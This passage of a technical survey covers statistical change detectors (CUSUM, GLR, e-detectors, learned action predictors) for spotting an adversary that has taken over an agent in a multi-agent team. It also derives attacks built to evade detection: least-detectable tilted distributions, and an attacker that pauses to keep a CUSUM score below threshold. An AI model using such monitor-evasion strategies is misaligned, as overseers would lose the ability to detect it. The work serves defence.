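The generalised likelihood ratio, or GLR, replaces the list with a family of distributions p_θ and uses whichever member fits the data best. For every possible starting step k, the observer computes the highest log-likelihood ratio that any θ in the family gives, and then takes the largest over k:

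G(t) = max over k ≤ t of [ max over θ of Σ log(p_θ(xᵢ)/p₀(xᵢ)), summed from i = k to t ].

With four actions and no restriction on the attack, the best-fitting distribution is the observed frequencies. For a run of n actions with frequencies p̂, the inner maximum is n × D(p̂‖p₀). In the twelve-step sequence from the four-action example, the blatant attack began at step 5, and the last eight actions were six b's, one a and one c. These eight actions give a value of 10.6, the highest for any starting step, so the GLR also finds the right starting point in this example. The CUSUM built for the blatant attack had a score of 9.7 at step 12.

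The GLR also fits an attack to normal data, so a single stray b scores 2.3, compared with 1.95 in the CUSUM. The GLR therefore needs a higher threshold for the same rate of false alarms, and its higher value doesn't mean that it is faster.

Lorden showed in 1971 that this handicap disappears to first order as γ grows. His theorem, which Kazari and colleagues restate in their paper on correlated equilibria, covers independent data and one-parameter exponential families, in which the log-likelihood ratio has the form θx − b(θ). It requires the weakest attack in the family to stay a fixed distance from normal play. As γ grows, the threshold then differs from log γ only by terms that are negligible relative to log γ, and the worst-case delay approaches log γ / D(p_θ‖p₀) for every θ in the family. This is the same first-order delay as if the observer had known θ from the start.

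The original GLR requires more computation after every observation, because each one adds another possible starting step to consider. Lai's window limits the computation here too, by considering only recent starting steps. *Quickest Change Detection with Post-Change Density Estimation* (Liang and Veeravalli, 2023) gives his conditions for the GLR. The window must be longer than log γ / D, which is roughly the detection delay, and the logarithm of its length must be small compared with log γ. Under these and some smoothness conditions, the windowed GLR still achieves the best possible first-order delay for every attack in the family.

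Xie and colleagues estimate that the computation per step is on the order of (log γ)², because each starting step in the window has its own fitted θ and its own sum. For the stealthy attack, a 57-step window requires summing about 1,650 terms at each step. With so few actions, the observer can keep running counts instead and do only 57 short calculations per step, but this doesn't work for a fitted neural-network policy.

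Choosing the window is also circular, because its length depends on D and hence on the unknown attack. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, raise this objection and add that theorists have worked out the best window only in the limit of rare false alarms. In practice, the observer would have to choose the weakest attack worth detecting and set the window for it. Lorden's own method for computing the statistic for one-parameter families requires the same choice. It runs a CUSUM for the weakest attack and compares the sums of the most recent observations with precomputed thresholds. The number of comparisons roughly equals the detection delay for the weakest attack.

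### Preparing for the hardest attack

A minimax test aims for the shortest delay under the worst attack in a given class. Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn (2009), in *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection*, found a condition under which a single CUSUM achieves this. The class must contain a least favourable distribution, roughly the attack closest to normal play. More exactly, high values of the log-likelihood ratio between this attack and normal play must be at least as probable under every other attack in the class as under this one. The CUSUM for the least favourable attack is then exactly optimal for the worst case under Lorden's criterion at any γ, not only in the limit. The theorem also allows a class of possible distributions for normal play, but it requires independent observations.

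For example, suppose the class contains every attack that lowers the probability of a from 0.7 to 0.5 or less, however the remaining probability is distributed. The least favourable attack plays a with probability 0.5 and b, c and d with probability 1/6 each. Its log-likelihood ratio is −0.34 for a and +0.51 for any other action, so the minimax test only checks whether the action is a. It detects the variant that uses c because it gives b and c equal weight.

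Detection takes longer when the attack is unknown. For an attack g, the first-order bound on the delay is log γ divided by the drift D(g‖p₀) − D(g‖q), where q is now the least favourable attack. At γ = 10,000 this gives 106 steps for the stealthy attack and its variant, compared with 57 for a CUSUM designed for the actual attack, and about 22 steps for the blatant attack, compared with 8. The observer could shorten the delay by narrowing the class of possible attacks. If it knew that the adversary always replaces a with b, the stealthy attack would be the least favourable one, and the delays would be 57 steps for the stealthy attack and 12.5 for the blatant one.

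Unnikrishnan and colleagues simulated the minimax test and the GLR on a standard problem with normally distributed observations of variance 1, whose mean changes from 0 to some θ between 0.1 and 3. The table gives the worst-case delay of a CUSUM that knows θ, at a mean time to false alarm of 1,000 steps, and how much longer the other two tests take.

| Mean after the change, θ | Delay of a CUSUM that knows θ (steps) | Extra delay, minimax CUSUM | Extra delay, GLR |
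| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 242.7 | none | 104% |
| 0.2 | 111.5 | 5% | 65% |
| 0.4 | 43.2 | 29% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 23.5 | 54% | 22% |
| 1.0 | 10.5 | 105% | 18% |

The GLR's delay is close to the best possible for strong changes but twice the best possible for the weakest one, even though in theory it loses nothing in the limit. The minimax test is slow for strong changes instead. At θ = 0.1, the first-order formula is far off. It gives 6.9/0.005 ≈ 1,380 steps for the CUSUM that knows θ, while the simulated delay is 243. The formula uses log γ = 6.9 as the threshold, but a threshold of about 2 is enough for a γ of 1,000 when each observation carries so little evidence. For weak attacks and moderate γ, a test's first-order optimality therefore does little to predict how it will compare with other tests.

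The minimax approach can also protect against errors in the observer's model of normal play. In another experiment, Unnikrishnan and colleagues allowed a fraction ε of the observations, before and after the change, to come from any distribution. The likelihood ratio for the least favourable pair of distributions is then the ordinary ratio with its highest and lowest values cut off, so no single observation can dominate the score. This would be useful for agents that choose actions deterministically, because a single action wrongly given zero probability in the observer's model would otherwise have an infinite score. For a change in mean from 0 to 1, the delay with ε = 0.05 was 15.1 steps, compared with 9.1 for a CUSUM based on the exact distributions. With ε = 0.005, the delays were 11.3 and 10.4 steps.

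Like the ordinary CUSUM, the test needs only one update per step. However, the least favourable distribution is difficult to find and may not exist for an arbitrary class of attacks. *Misspecified and Asymptotically Minimax Robust Quickest Change Diagnosis* (Molloy, 2020) extends the approach to problems where the observer must also identify the type of change. Its simulations suggest that the approach remains an alternative to GLR methods that requires less computation.

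### False-alarm limits for dependent data

Most of these guarantees assume that observations are independent and that their distribution in normal play is fully known. Shin and colleagues prove a false-alarm guarantee under much weaker assumptions. They define an e-detector as a non-negative statistic M whose average value in normal play, when any stopping rule stops, is at most the average number of steps taken. The observer raises the alarm when M reaches γ. Since M is then at least γ, the mean number of steps before a false alarm must also be at least γ. The proof does not require a large γ or independent data.

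Such a statistic can come from a series of bets. At each step the observer adds one unit to its stake and bets everything on there being an attack. Before seeing the action, it assigns a multiplier to each possible action, and L(t) is the multiplier of the action that the victim then takes:

M(t) = L(t) × (M(t−1) + 1).

The multiplier need only average at most 1 in normal play, given everything seen so far. The bets are then fair or unfavourable, so the observer cannot expect to have more than it has put in. Replacing M(t−1) + 1 with the larger of M(t−1) and 1 gives a CUSUM version, but Shin and colleagues recommend the sum because it raises the alarm no later than the CUSUM version at the same threshold.

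Suppose the observer knows only that a normal victim chooses an action other than a with probability at most 0.3, whatever has happened before. The observer can use a multiplier of 5/3 for any other action and 5/7 for a, since the expected multiplier for a normal victim is then at most 0.3 × 5/3 + 0.7 × 5/7 = 1. These are the likelihood ratios of the minimax test above. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the victim's probabilities change with every situation, as they do in a game, as long as this limit holds.

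The same idea helps with partial observation, where the exact likelihood ratio requires a separate sum for each possible starting step of the attack. If the observer can compute the normal probability of each action given its own past data, p₀(a | past), it can choose any guess q(a | past) for the probability under attack before seeing the action, then use q/p₀ as the multiplier. The observer then needs only one running statistic. The multiplier averages 1 in normal play however bad the guess is, though a bad guess makes the attack harder to detect.

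An error in p₀ is more serious. If the multiplier averages 1.02 in normal play, the expected stake compounds, and the upper limit on the average of M reaches 10,000 after about 270 steps instead of 10,000 steps. False alarms may still be rare, but the theorem no longer guarantees this. A cautious bound on p₀, such as "at most 0.3", is therefore safer than a precise estimate whose error is unknown.

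The guarantee on delay needs more assumptions than the one on false alarms. Shin and colleagues assume that the data after the change are independent of the data before it and statistically stable over time. If they are also independent of each other, and the multiplier depends only on the current observation, the worst-case average delay is at most

log γ / m + v/m² + 1,

where m and v are the mean and variance of log L under attack, and m is positive. Unlike the first-order formula, this bound holds at any γ. With the multipliers 5/3 and 5/7 and a γ of 10,000, it is about 23 corrupted actions for the blatant attack and 130 for the stealthy one. In a game, the state left over from normal play affects what happens after the takeover, so the bound does not apply directly.

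For unknown attacks, Shin and colleagues use mixtures, which are averages of several e-detectors. A mixture is itself an e-detector and uses the same threshold. Taking the maximum instead of the average would generally lose the false-alarm guarantee. Computation is proportional to the number of components, which can be fixed or grow slowly with time.

One test of the method used the points difference in each regular-season game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. The only assumptions were that no difference exceeds 80 points and that the team's average was at most −1 before the change. The goal was to detect a rise in the average to more than +1. With γ set to 1,000 games, the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team. The test shows that the method can run on irregular real data, but it does not measure detection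 speed because it uses a single series with no agreed change point.

### Learning the attack from its first actions

The observer can also estimate the attack from the victim's latest actions and use the estimate in a CUSUM. In the test that Xie and colleagues propose, the observer fits θ to the last w observations before the current one and updates

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1)) + log(p_θ̂(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ)),

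where θ̂ is the fitted value. Since the fit doesn't use xₜ, it is a guess made in advance, like the bets in an e-detector. The likelihood ratio therefore averages 1 in normal play, and a threshold of log γ guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ. The GLR lacks this property because it scores each observation with a distribution fitted partly to that same observation.

Estimation error slows detection. If θ has d free parameters and the observer uses maximum likelihood, the score gains about D − d/(2w) per step under attack instead of D. A longer window improves the estimate, but it still contains normal data for the first w steps of an attack. Xie and colleagues show that the best window grows in proportion to √log γ, much more slowly than the delay. With such a window, the test matches the first-order delay log γ / D. If each estimate takes time proportional to the window, the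 computation per step is also of order √log γ.

Four action probabilities that add up to 1 have three free parameters. At γ = 10,000, the formula for the best window gives about 3 steps for the blatant attack and 23 for the stealthy one. Estimating the stealthy attack would therefore take almost a whole 25-step episode. With a three-step window, some actions will usually be missing, and the observer must give them a small positive probability to keep their scores from being minus infinity. The theorem also excludes families of attacks that contain normal play, so the observer must also specify a minimum deviation from it.

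Because the best window depends on the attack, Xie and colleagues also propose running all windows from 1 to some maximum W in parallel, with the threshold raised to log(Wγ). The test can then start after a single observation. The first-order guarantee still holds, but the detection delay approaches log γ / D slowly. Its relative excess shrinks like 1/√log γ, compared with 1/log γ for a CUSUM designed for a known attack. Squaring γ, for example from 10,000 to 100 million, reduces this excess by only about 30 percent.

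Liang and Veeravalli do not assume a parametric family. They assume that the distribution without an attack is known and that the density under attack is smooth enough to estimate from data, but they need no recordings of past attacks. One of their tests uses the same recursion as above with a density estimate in place of p_θ̂. The other is a GLR test in which the observer scores each observation in the window with a density estimated from the others, so that no observation inflates its own score. They prove that both tests are first-order optimal for independent data. For the GLR test, the false-alarm limit also holds only asymptotically, and the window must again be at least as long as the delay.

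These tests suit continuous actions, such as a drone's velocity, but they need much more data as the number of dimensions grows. For a kernel estimate of a density with smoothness 2 (a measure of how gradually it varies), the guaranteed mean squared error falls as w^−0.8 with one dimension and as w^−0.4 with six. Halving the error takes 2.4 times as much data with one dimension and 5.7 times as much with six. Liang and Veeravalli note that several earlier methods, based on kernels, nearest neighbours, one-class classifiers or neural networks, have no explicit guarantees on the detection delay.

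### The tests compared

In the table, g is the actual attack, D stands for D(g‖p₀), and the delays are first-order limits for independent data unless noted otherwise.

| Test | What the observer must specify | False alarms | Delay | Work per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUSUM for one guess q | p₀ and one attack | At least γ steps apart on average, with threshold log γ | log γ / (D − D(g‖q)) if the drift is positive, otherwise a power of γ | One update |
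| List or mixture of K attacks | p₀ and K attacks | At least γ, with threshold log(Kγ) for a list | At most log(Kγ)/D for a listed attack (equal weights in a mixture) | K updates |
| Window-limited GLR | p₀, a parametric family and the weakest attack of interest | γ in the limit | log γ / D for every attack in the family | Order (log γ)² |
| Minimax CUSUM | Classes of normal behaviour and attacks with a least favourable pair | At least γ for every normal distribution in the class | Shortest possible worst case, at any γ | One update |
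| Mixture of e-detectors | Limits on normal behaviour and a range of attacks | At least γ, also for dependent data | Upper bounds at any γ, for stable data after the change | One update per component |
| CUSUM with fitted parameters | p₀ and a parametric family that excludes p₀ | At least γ, with threshold log γ | log γ / D if the window grows suitably | Order √log γ |
| GLR with estimated density | p₀ and a smoothness condition | γ in the limit | log γ / D | Repeated density estimates in a window at least as long as the delay |

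For short episodes, the false-alarm column matters more than the first-order delays, which the tests achieve only when γ is very large. A team can control false alarms without knowing the attack if it can describe, even loosely, how a normal member behaves.

### Proofs for multi-agent games

A limited literature search found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that proves a bound on the alarm delay for corrupted actions in a general Markov game or a partially observed team, whether the attack is known or unknown. The nearest results don't measure alarm delay. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes how many samples an agent must learn from to detect, with probability 1 − δ, an adversary that has itself learned from a given number of samples. The required number grows in proportion to the adversary's, and no detection method can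 improve on this order of growth. These samples are used for learning, so their number is not the number of steps between a takeover and an alarm. *BARD-MARL* evaluates its rankings by precision, recall and AUC.

If the observer can compute the normal probability of each action from what it has seen, the betting argument limits false alarms in any game, but no proof yet covers the detection delay under an unknown attack. The theorems on delay assume that evidence accumulates at a steady rate. An adversary can change its policy from step to step, so a policy fitted to its earlier actions may predict the next one poorly. Under partial observation, the evidence may also stop accumulating.

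Kazari and colleagues write that no analytical framework exists for the contest between attacker and defender in the general multi-agent case. As a first step, they solve a repeated game in which the players' actions do not affect later states.

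## A repeated game with proven guarantees against a strategic attacker

Kazari and colleagues solve a repeated game with no states and no learning, but with a strategic attacker that weighs the damage it does in each round against the number of rounds it can last before the alarm. In the limit of rare false alarms, they prove which attack is best for the attacker and which stopping rule is the best response to that attack.

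### Correlated equilibrium and the mediator

The players take their cues from a mediator, such as a map server that recommends routes to drivers. In every round the mediator draws a joint action a from a known distribution π and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. Formally, for every player i and every rule σ that swaps recommended actions for other actions,

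Σ π(a) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ π(a) uᵢ(σ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ is player i's payoff and a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, the players choose independently. Coordination through a mediator can give them a higher total payoff than any Nash equilibrium does.

The running example is an extended Game of Chicken in which two players each choose from three actions, A, B and C. The mediator uses six of the nine possible action pairs.

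| Recommendation (player 1, player 2) | Probability | Payoff to player 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, C | 1/3 | 9 |
| C, C | 1/4 | 7 |
| A, B | 1/36 | 6 |
| B, B | 1/36 | 5 |
| C, A | 1/3 | 3 |
| B, A | 1/36 | 1 |

Player 1 earns 6.08 per round on average. If the mediator recommends C to player 1, it has recommended A to the other player with probability 4/7 and C with probability 3/7. Player 1 then earns 4.71 on average by obeying, 3.86 by switching to A and 2.29 by switching to B, so player 1 obeys.

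### What the adversary controls and what the victim sees

From an unknown round t₀ on, the adversary replaces π with its own distribution τ, which stays the same in every round. The players keep obeying the recommendations. The adversary wants to reduce the payoff of one player, here called the victim, whose actions are corrupted only through the recommendations. The victim is also the observer. It knows π, sees only its own payoffs U₁, U₂, …, and decides after each one whether to raise the alarm. It cannot distinguish joint actions that give it the same payoff, so both π and τ can be treated as distributions over its payoffs.

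Kazari and colleagues treat the contest as a zero-sum game. If the alarm is false, the victim receives a fixed penalty C. If it is true, the penalty is the payoff the victim has lost since t₀, compared with the normal average. In both cases, the payoff earned before the attack or the false alarm counts in the victim's favour. The adversary can decide when to start the attack based on the payoffs so far.

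The adversary must also cause an average loss of at least ε per round. Without this minimum, it would do best by causing almost no damage per round for an almost unlimited time, which is impossible in a game of finite length.

### The least detectable way to lower a payoff

If the victim knew τ, it would run the CUSUM for τ, with a first-order delay of log γ / D(τ‖π). For any given KL divergence, the adversary therefore wants the largest possible loss. It minimises the mean payoff Σ τ(u)u subject to D(τ‖π) ≤ δ and Σ τ(u) = 1. With multipliers η and λ for the two constraints, setting the derivative with respect to τ(u) to zero gives

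u + η(log(τ(u)/π(u)) + 1) + λ = 0.

The logarithm of τ(u)/π(u) must therefore fall in a straight line as the payoff u rises. Solving for τ and writing θ for 1/η gives the tilted distribution

τ_θ(u) = π(u)e^(−θu) / Σ π(m)e^(−θm),

where the sum runs over all payoffs m. At θ = 0 it equals π, and as θ grows it shifts towards the lowest payoff. It never uses a payoff that has probability zero in normal play, since that would reveal the attack at once.

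In Chicken, a θ of about 0.07 lowers the victim's average payoff per round by 0.5. The probability of a payoff of 9 falls from 0.33 to 0.27, that of a 7 falls from 0.25 to 0.23, and that of a 3 rises from 0.33 to 0.41. These changes are small enough that a few rounds of such play look ordinary.

The adversary still has to choose θ. Its total damage is the loss per round times the delay, or to first order

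log γ × (loss per round) / D(τ_θ‖π).

For small θ, the loss per round is about θ times the variance of the payoff, and the KL divergence is about θ²/2 times the variance. The total damage is then about 2 log γ / θ, so a weaker attack does more damage before it is caught. Kazari and colleagues prove in their appendix that the damage falls as θ rises over its whole range. The table applies the formula to Chicken at a γ of 50,000 rounds.

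| θ | Loss per round | KL divergence | First-order delay (rounds) | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 611 | 305 |
| 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.029 | 376 | 240 |
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.036 | 305 | 216 |
| infinite (always the payoff of 1) | 5.08 | 3.58 | 3 | 15 |

The best attack is thus the weakest one allowed, τ_θmin, which costs the victim exactly ε per round.

### Two theorems

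Both theorems use the stopping rule T*, the generalised test from Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, applied to all tilted distributions with θ ≥ θmin. They hold as C goes to infinity, with the threshold of T* set so that

C = (normal mean payoff) × (mean time to false alarm) + ε × (mean delay under τ_θmin).

In Chicken, a γ of 50,000 is therefore the right choice if a false alarm causes a loss of about 304,000. Nearly all of that loss is the payoff the victim expects over 50,000 rounds.

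Theorem 1 lets the adversary commit first. The victim knows the adversary's strategy and responds with the best stopping rule. The theorem covers every fixed τ that costs at least ε per round and every starting time that depends only on past payoffs and chance. Among these strategies, τ_θmin with a suitable random starting time t₀* guarantees the adversary the most:

sup over τ and t₀ of [ inf over T of E(cost) ] ∼ E(cost of T* against τ_θmin starting at t₀*),

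where ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. Against this attack, T* is asymptotically a best response.

The proof builds on *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure* (Ritov, 1990), which showed that CUSUM is the best response to a particular random rule for choosing the change point. Under that rule, the adversary can start attacking only when the victim's score has just been reset to zero, and is more likely to do so when the payoffs so far point more strongly to normal play.

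Theorem 2 lets the victim commit first, so that the adversary knows the stopping rule. Here the adversary may choose any starting time but only a tilted distribution with θ ≥ θmin:

inf over T of [ sup over t₀ and over τ_θ with θ ≥ θmin of E(cost) ] ∼ E(cost of T* against τ_θmin starting in round 1).

No other rule guarantees the victim a lower cost against these attacks, to first order.

### When the attacker leaves the family

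Theorem 2 is restricted to tilted distributions because they form an exponential family, and Lorden's optimality result for T* holds within such a family. Other distributions can also make the victim lose ε per round, and Theorem 2 gives no guarantee against them. Kazari and colleagues warn that an adversary who knows the victim uses T* might do more damage with one of these distributions, but they give no example of such an attack.

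A short calculation suggests that the adversary has little to gain. The log-likelihood ratio of τ_θmin is a linear function of the payoff. In Chicken it is

l(u) = 0.0706 × (5.83 − u),

so the CUSUM for τ_θmin just adds up how far each payoff falls short of 5.83. Its average rise per round depends only on the mean payoff, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Any attack that costs at least ε per round therefore makes the score rise at least as fast as τ_θmin does. Since T* includes this CUSUM and never stops later than it, the first-order delay is at most log γ / D(τ_θmin‖π). A costlier attack makes the score rise so much faster that the total loss falls. An attacker outside the family can therefore gain only through terms that grow more slowly than log γ, though these may still matter at realistic values of γ.

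The same argument works for an adversary that changes its distribution from round to round, if the expected loss in each round, conditional on the history, is at least ε.

### The detector step by step

The victim chooses the minimum loss ε and the mean time to false alarm γ. The detector then works as follows.

1. Find the θmin at which the tilted distribution has a mean payoff exactly ε below normal.
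2. Set a threshold μ, which is log γ to first order.
3. After each payoff, update the CUSUM for τ_θmin and raise the alarm if it exceeds μ.
4. For each k up to μ / D(τ_θmin‖π), also raise the alarm if the average of the last k payoffs is below a limit computed in advance. The limit is the mean payoff of the tilted distribution whose KL divergence from π is μ/k.
5. Whenever the CUSUM returns to zero, discard all earlier payoffs.

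Step 4 detects attacks stronger than τ_θmin sooner than the CUSUM would. In Chicken, with μ = log 50,000 ≈ 10.8, the victim raises the alarm if, for example, its average payoff is below 4.85 over the last 100 rounds or below 3.41 over the last 20. The longest window it checks is 611 rounds.

The exact threshold needs care. For a single test that starts at a given round, let α = 1/γ be the permitted probability of ever raising a false alarm. Kazari and colleagues take their formula for μ from Lorden (1973), in *Open-Ended Tests for Koopman-Darmois Families*:

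μ = log(3(D + 1)²) − log(α|log α|), with D = D(τ_θmin‖π).

For Chicken at α = 1/50,000, this gives a threshold of 9.57, which is too low. Three payoffs of 1 in a row raise the alarm, and in normal play the first three rounds of a test produce this sequence with probability 1/46,656, which alone exceeds α. Anyone who builds the detector should therefore check the threshold by simulation.

### Results in the Game of Chicken

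Kazari and colleagues simulated 1,000 episodes of up to 100,000 rounds for normal play and for each of four attacks. Three attacks used the tilted distributions with θ = 0.07, 0.09 and 0.10, and the fourth used a distribution drawn at random from those that cause a loss of at least 0.5 per round. The weakest tilted attack did the most damage. The detection delay grew with the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm, as the theory predicts.

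At γ = 50,000, the delay for that attack was about 500 rounds and the loss was just under 250. The first-order formula overestimates both, giving 611 rounds and a loss of 305. This is partly because it ignores the score's floor at zero, which makes the score reach the threshold about 1/D ≈ 56 rounds earlier. The checks in step 4 can also raise the alarm before the CUSUM does.

Those checks require the victim to use a higher threshold. By a random-walk approximation, a plain CUSUM for τ_θmin, with its threshold adjusted to the same γ, would detect the weakest attack in about 330 rounds. By the linear-score argument, its first-order limit on the total loss also holds for every attack that causes a loss of at least ε per round. The simpler test may be better if the victim cares only about the worst total loss. T* is better if the victim also wants to detect strong attacks as fast as possible.

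The random attack was also easy to detect, but this is little evidence about the gap in Theorem 2. An adversary exploiting the gap would choose a distribution close to normal play, and a randomly drawn one tends to be far from it.

Kazari and colleagues use a 500-round game to show how a victim might choose ε. The total normal payoff is about 3,040, so a loss of 250 is about 8 percent. An attack weaker than τ_θmin may go undetected to the end, but it reduces the payoff by less than 0.5 per round, or less than 250 in total.

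The example works because the delay at ε = 0.5 is about as long as the game. A smaller ε would leave the victim still waiting for the alarm when the game ended, while a larger one would let more attacks fall below the minimum. For a game of N rounds, the first-order formula gives the ε that balances these effects as ε ≈ √(2V log γ / N), where V is the variance of the payoff (6.97 in Chicken). The worst total loss then grows as √N, so making the game four times as long doubles the victim's worst total loss but halves that loss as a share of its payoff.

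### A road network with 528 players

The larger test uses a standard model of the Sioux Falls road network, with 24 nodes and 76 edges. Each of 528 players sends goods between two nodes by one of five routes and wants to minimise the total travel time, which depends on how much traffic the other players put on the same roads.

There are 5^528 joint actions, a 370-digit number, which is too many to compute a correlated equilibrium directly. Kazari and colleagues instead ran a learning algorithm that finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Under this weaker condition, a player has no reason to ignore the mediator before seeing its recommendation, but may have one afterwards. The detector needs the victim's normal payoff distribution, which Kazari and colleagues obtained by sorting one player's payoffs into 1,000 bins. The detector doesn't rely on the equilibrium condition, which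 only explains why the players obey the mediator.

After rescaling, the normal mean payoff was 4.77, and the minimum loss ε was 0.1, or about 2 percent of that mean. The tilted attacks had θ = 0.18, 0.48 and 0.88, and episodes lasted 10,000 rounds. The detector caught these attacks and a random one, and limited the loss. But the simulations covered mean times to false alarm only about a tenth as long as in Chicken, a range too narrow to show that the delay grows logarithmically.

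For small θ, the KL divergence is about θε/2, or 0.009 for the weakest attack. At a γ of 5,000, the first-order delay would be about 950 rounds, a tenth of an episode. The number of players does not enter this calculation, because the victim monitors a single number. Adding players makes π harder to find, but it doesn't make the payoffs harder to monitor once π is known.

### What separates this game from reinforcement learning

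Kazari and colleagues describe their game as a special case of the Dec-POMDP in which actions do not affect the state and the recommendations are the players' observations. The damage from a corrupted round therefore ends with that round. In a foraging game, by contrast, an agent that walks away from food may reduce its team's reward ten steps later and leave its teammates in unfamiliar positions. To find the best trade-off there, the adversary would have to replace u with the long-run payoff after each action, and would usually have to learn that payoff by trial and error.

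The proofs also require independent payoffs, both to apply Lorden's theorem and to multiply the loss per round by the expected delay. In a game with states, a low payoff may result from an earlier bad position rather than an attack.

The assumption of a fixed τ rules out an adversary that pauses. Suppose that in Chicken the adversary uses τ_θmin until the score of a plain CUSUM with threshold 10.8 reaches 5, restores normal play until the score returns to zero, and then repeats the cycle. It can track the score because the model lets it see the payoffs. By a random-walk approximation, this adversary goes undetected for about 170,000 rounds, and the victim loses about 38,000 in total. Under a fixed attack with the same average loss of 0.22 per round, detection would take about 5,000 rounds and the victim would lose about 1,200. The average loss in both cases is below the minimum of 0.5, so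 neither case contradicts the theorems, but in a long game the victim cannot count on the adversary to respect that minimum.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Betting on Equilibrium*, take up games with states. Their monitor sees the state and every action, and tests whether each player follows a known policy π or a known alternative. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of a player's actions and raises the alarm when the product reaches a threshold b. Their theorem bounds the expected number of steps to detection by

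(log b + c) / I,

where c is the largest possible log-likelihood ratio of a single action, in absolute value, and I is the state-averaged KL divergence defined earlier for fully observed games. In a simulated soccer game on a five-by-four grid, players followed the alternative policy with weight w and the normal one otherwise, and the detection time grew as 1/w², as the formula predicts.

The bound applies to a deviation present from the first step, so it does not bound the delay after a change point. It also requires a condition on how quickly the game moves between states. Suppose the two policies differ in only half of the states, and the game stays in each half for 1,000 steps on average. With probability 1/2, the test starts in the half where the policies agree and has to wait about 1,000 steps for its first evidence. The expected detection time is then at least 500 steps, even if the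 formula gives six. This initial wait becomes negligible for very large b, but a short episode may end before the game reaches a state where the policies differ.

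## Building a detector from predictions of teammates' actions

All the tests described so far require the distribution of the victim's actions in normal play. In the repeated game, it comes from the mediator's known distribution. For a trained team, there is no formula for it, because each agent's policy is a neural network that responds to observations its teammates don't see. Kazari and colleagues therefore have the observer learn the distribution from examples. Their 2023 detector handles discrete actions, such as the moves in foraging, and their 2025 detector handles continuous ones, such as the forces on a robot's joints.

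### Recording normal play and training the predictor

The team finishes training first, and its policies then stay fixed. Kazari and colleagues prescribe this order because the predictor would otherwise be learning from policies that kept changing. The team then plays normal episodes. At every step, each observer records its own history of observations and actions, along with the watched teammate's action. Neither the 2023 detector nor the 2025 detector needs recordings of attacks. The 2023 detector used 20,000 normal episodes. The 2025 detector used 5,000 each for Multiwalker, in which two-legged robots carry a package together, and Pistonball, in which a row of pistons moves a ball. It used 20,000 for Tag, in which three predators chase a prey, and for World Comm, a larger pursuit game.

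The predictor is a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal memory at every step, so its prediction can depend on the observer's whole history. For discrete actions, the last layer is a softmax, which turns the network's outputs into positive probabilities that add up to 1. Training maximizes the average log-probability that the network assigns to the actions the teammate took.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best possible prediction is p₀(a | the observer's history), the average which is hard to calculate exactly under partial observation. The network estimates this average directly from the recordings.

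If each of K agents uses a separate network to predict each teammate's actions, the team needs K(K − 1) networks, or 90 for the ten pistons in Pistonball. Parameter sharing reduces this to K by using one network for all observers of the same teammate. It requires all agents' observations to have the same dimension and some symmetry, so that one observer's view resembles another's. Kazari and colleagues tested sharing against two attacks in four games. The AUC changed by less than 0.04 in all eight cases and rose in three. They attribute the gains to the shared network learning from more recordings.

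The recordings must resemble deployment conditions. In *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025) trained a similar predictor entirely on simulations of a robot swarm that spreads out to monitor an area. They then ran it on real robots, whose noise and communication problems were absent from the training data. The detector still worked, but it missed somewhat more of the hostile robots, especially when the researchers allowed few false alarms.

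Recordings of normal play also have gaps that more recordings cannot fill. After a takeover, the victim may lead the team into situations that never arise in normal play, where the predictor has to extrapolate for every teammate, including the uncorrupted ones.

### Scoring a discrete action

The normality score compares the action taken with the most probable one:

z(t) = log( p(aₜ) / max over a of p(a) ),

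where p is the predicted distribution at step t. The score is zero if the teammate takes the most probable action and negative otherwise. If the predictor gives action a a probability of 0.7 and each of three others 0.1, the score is 0 for a and log(1/7) ≈ −1.95 for the others.

Dividing by the largest probability accounts for the predictor's confidence. An action with probability 0.2 is unremarkable if no action is more probable, but it deserves attention if another has a probability of 0.8.

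An older score, from *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019), averages the same ratio without the logarithm to test whether an agent follows a hypothesised behaviour. The plain ratio is close to zero for every very improbable action. If the most probable action has probability 0.9, an action of probability 0.05 scores 0.056 and one of probability 0.001 scores 0.001. With the logarithm, they score −2.9 and −6.8, so the rarer action counts for more than twice as much.

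The 2023 detector averages the scores over the last w steps, or over all steps so far if there are fewer than w, and raises the alarm when the average falls below a threshold. In most of the experiments w is infinite, so the average covers the whole episode.

An average over the whole episode reacts slowly to an attack that starts late. Suppose the predicted probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 at every step and the threshold is −1. A normal teammate's score averages −0.58. The score averages −1.75 under the blatant attack from the earlier four-action example, which takes b with probability 0.7. If that attack starts after 50 normal steps, the overall average takes about 28 corrupted actions to reach −1. A ten-step window takes about four, but normal play then falls below the threshold in about 5 percent of windows. The designer has to lower the threshold to prevent these false alarms,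 which increases the delay again.

Wenger and colleagues average a robot's log-probabilities over the whole task. Their detector correctly flagged one hostile robot early on, but the robot then moved normally until its average recovered and the flag disappeared. A CUSUM would have raised its alarm before those later movements could affect the result.

### Why the expected score depends on the state

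A CUSUM on scores needs a reference value, since it accumulates departures from what is normal. For discrete actions, no single reference value exists. The expected score in normal play is

Σ p(a) log( p(a) / max p ) = log(1 / max p) − H(p),

where H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a) is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. This expectation changes whenever the prediction does. The table gives it for four predictions, along with the expected score of a victim that picks one of the four actions at random.

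| Predicted probabilities | Expected score in normal play | Expected score of a random victim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.14 | −3.43 |
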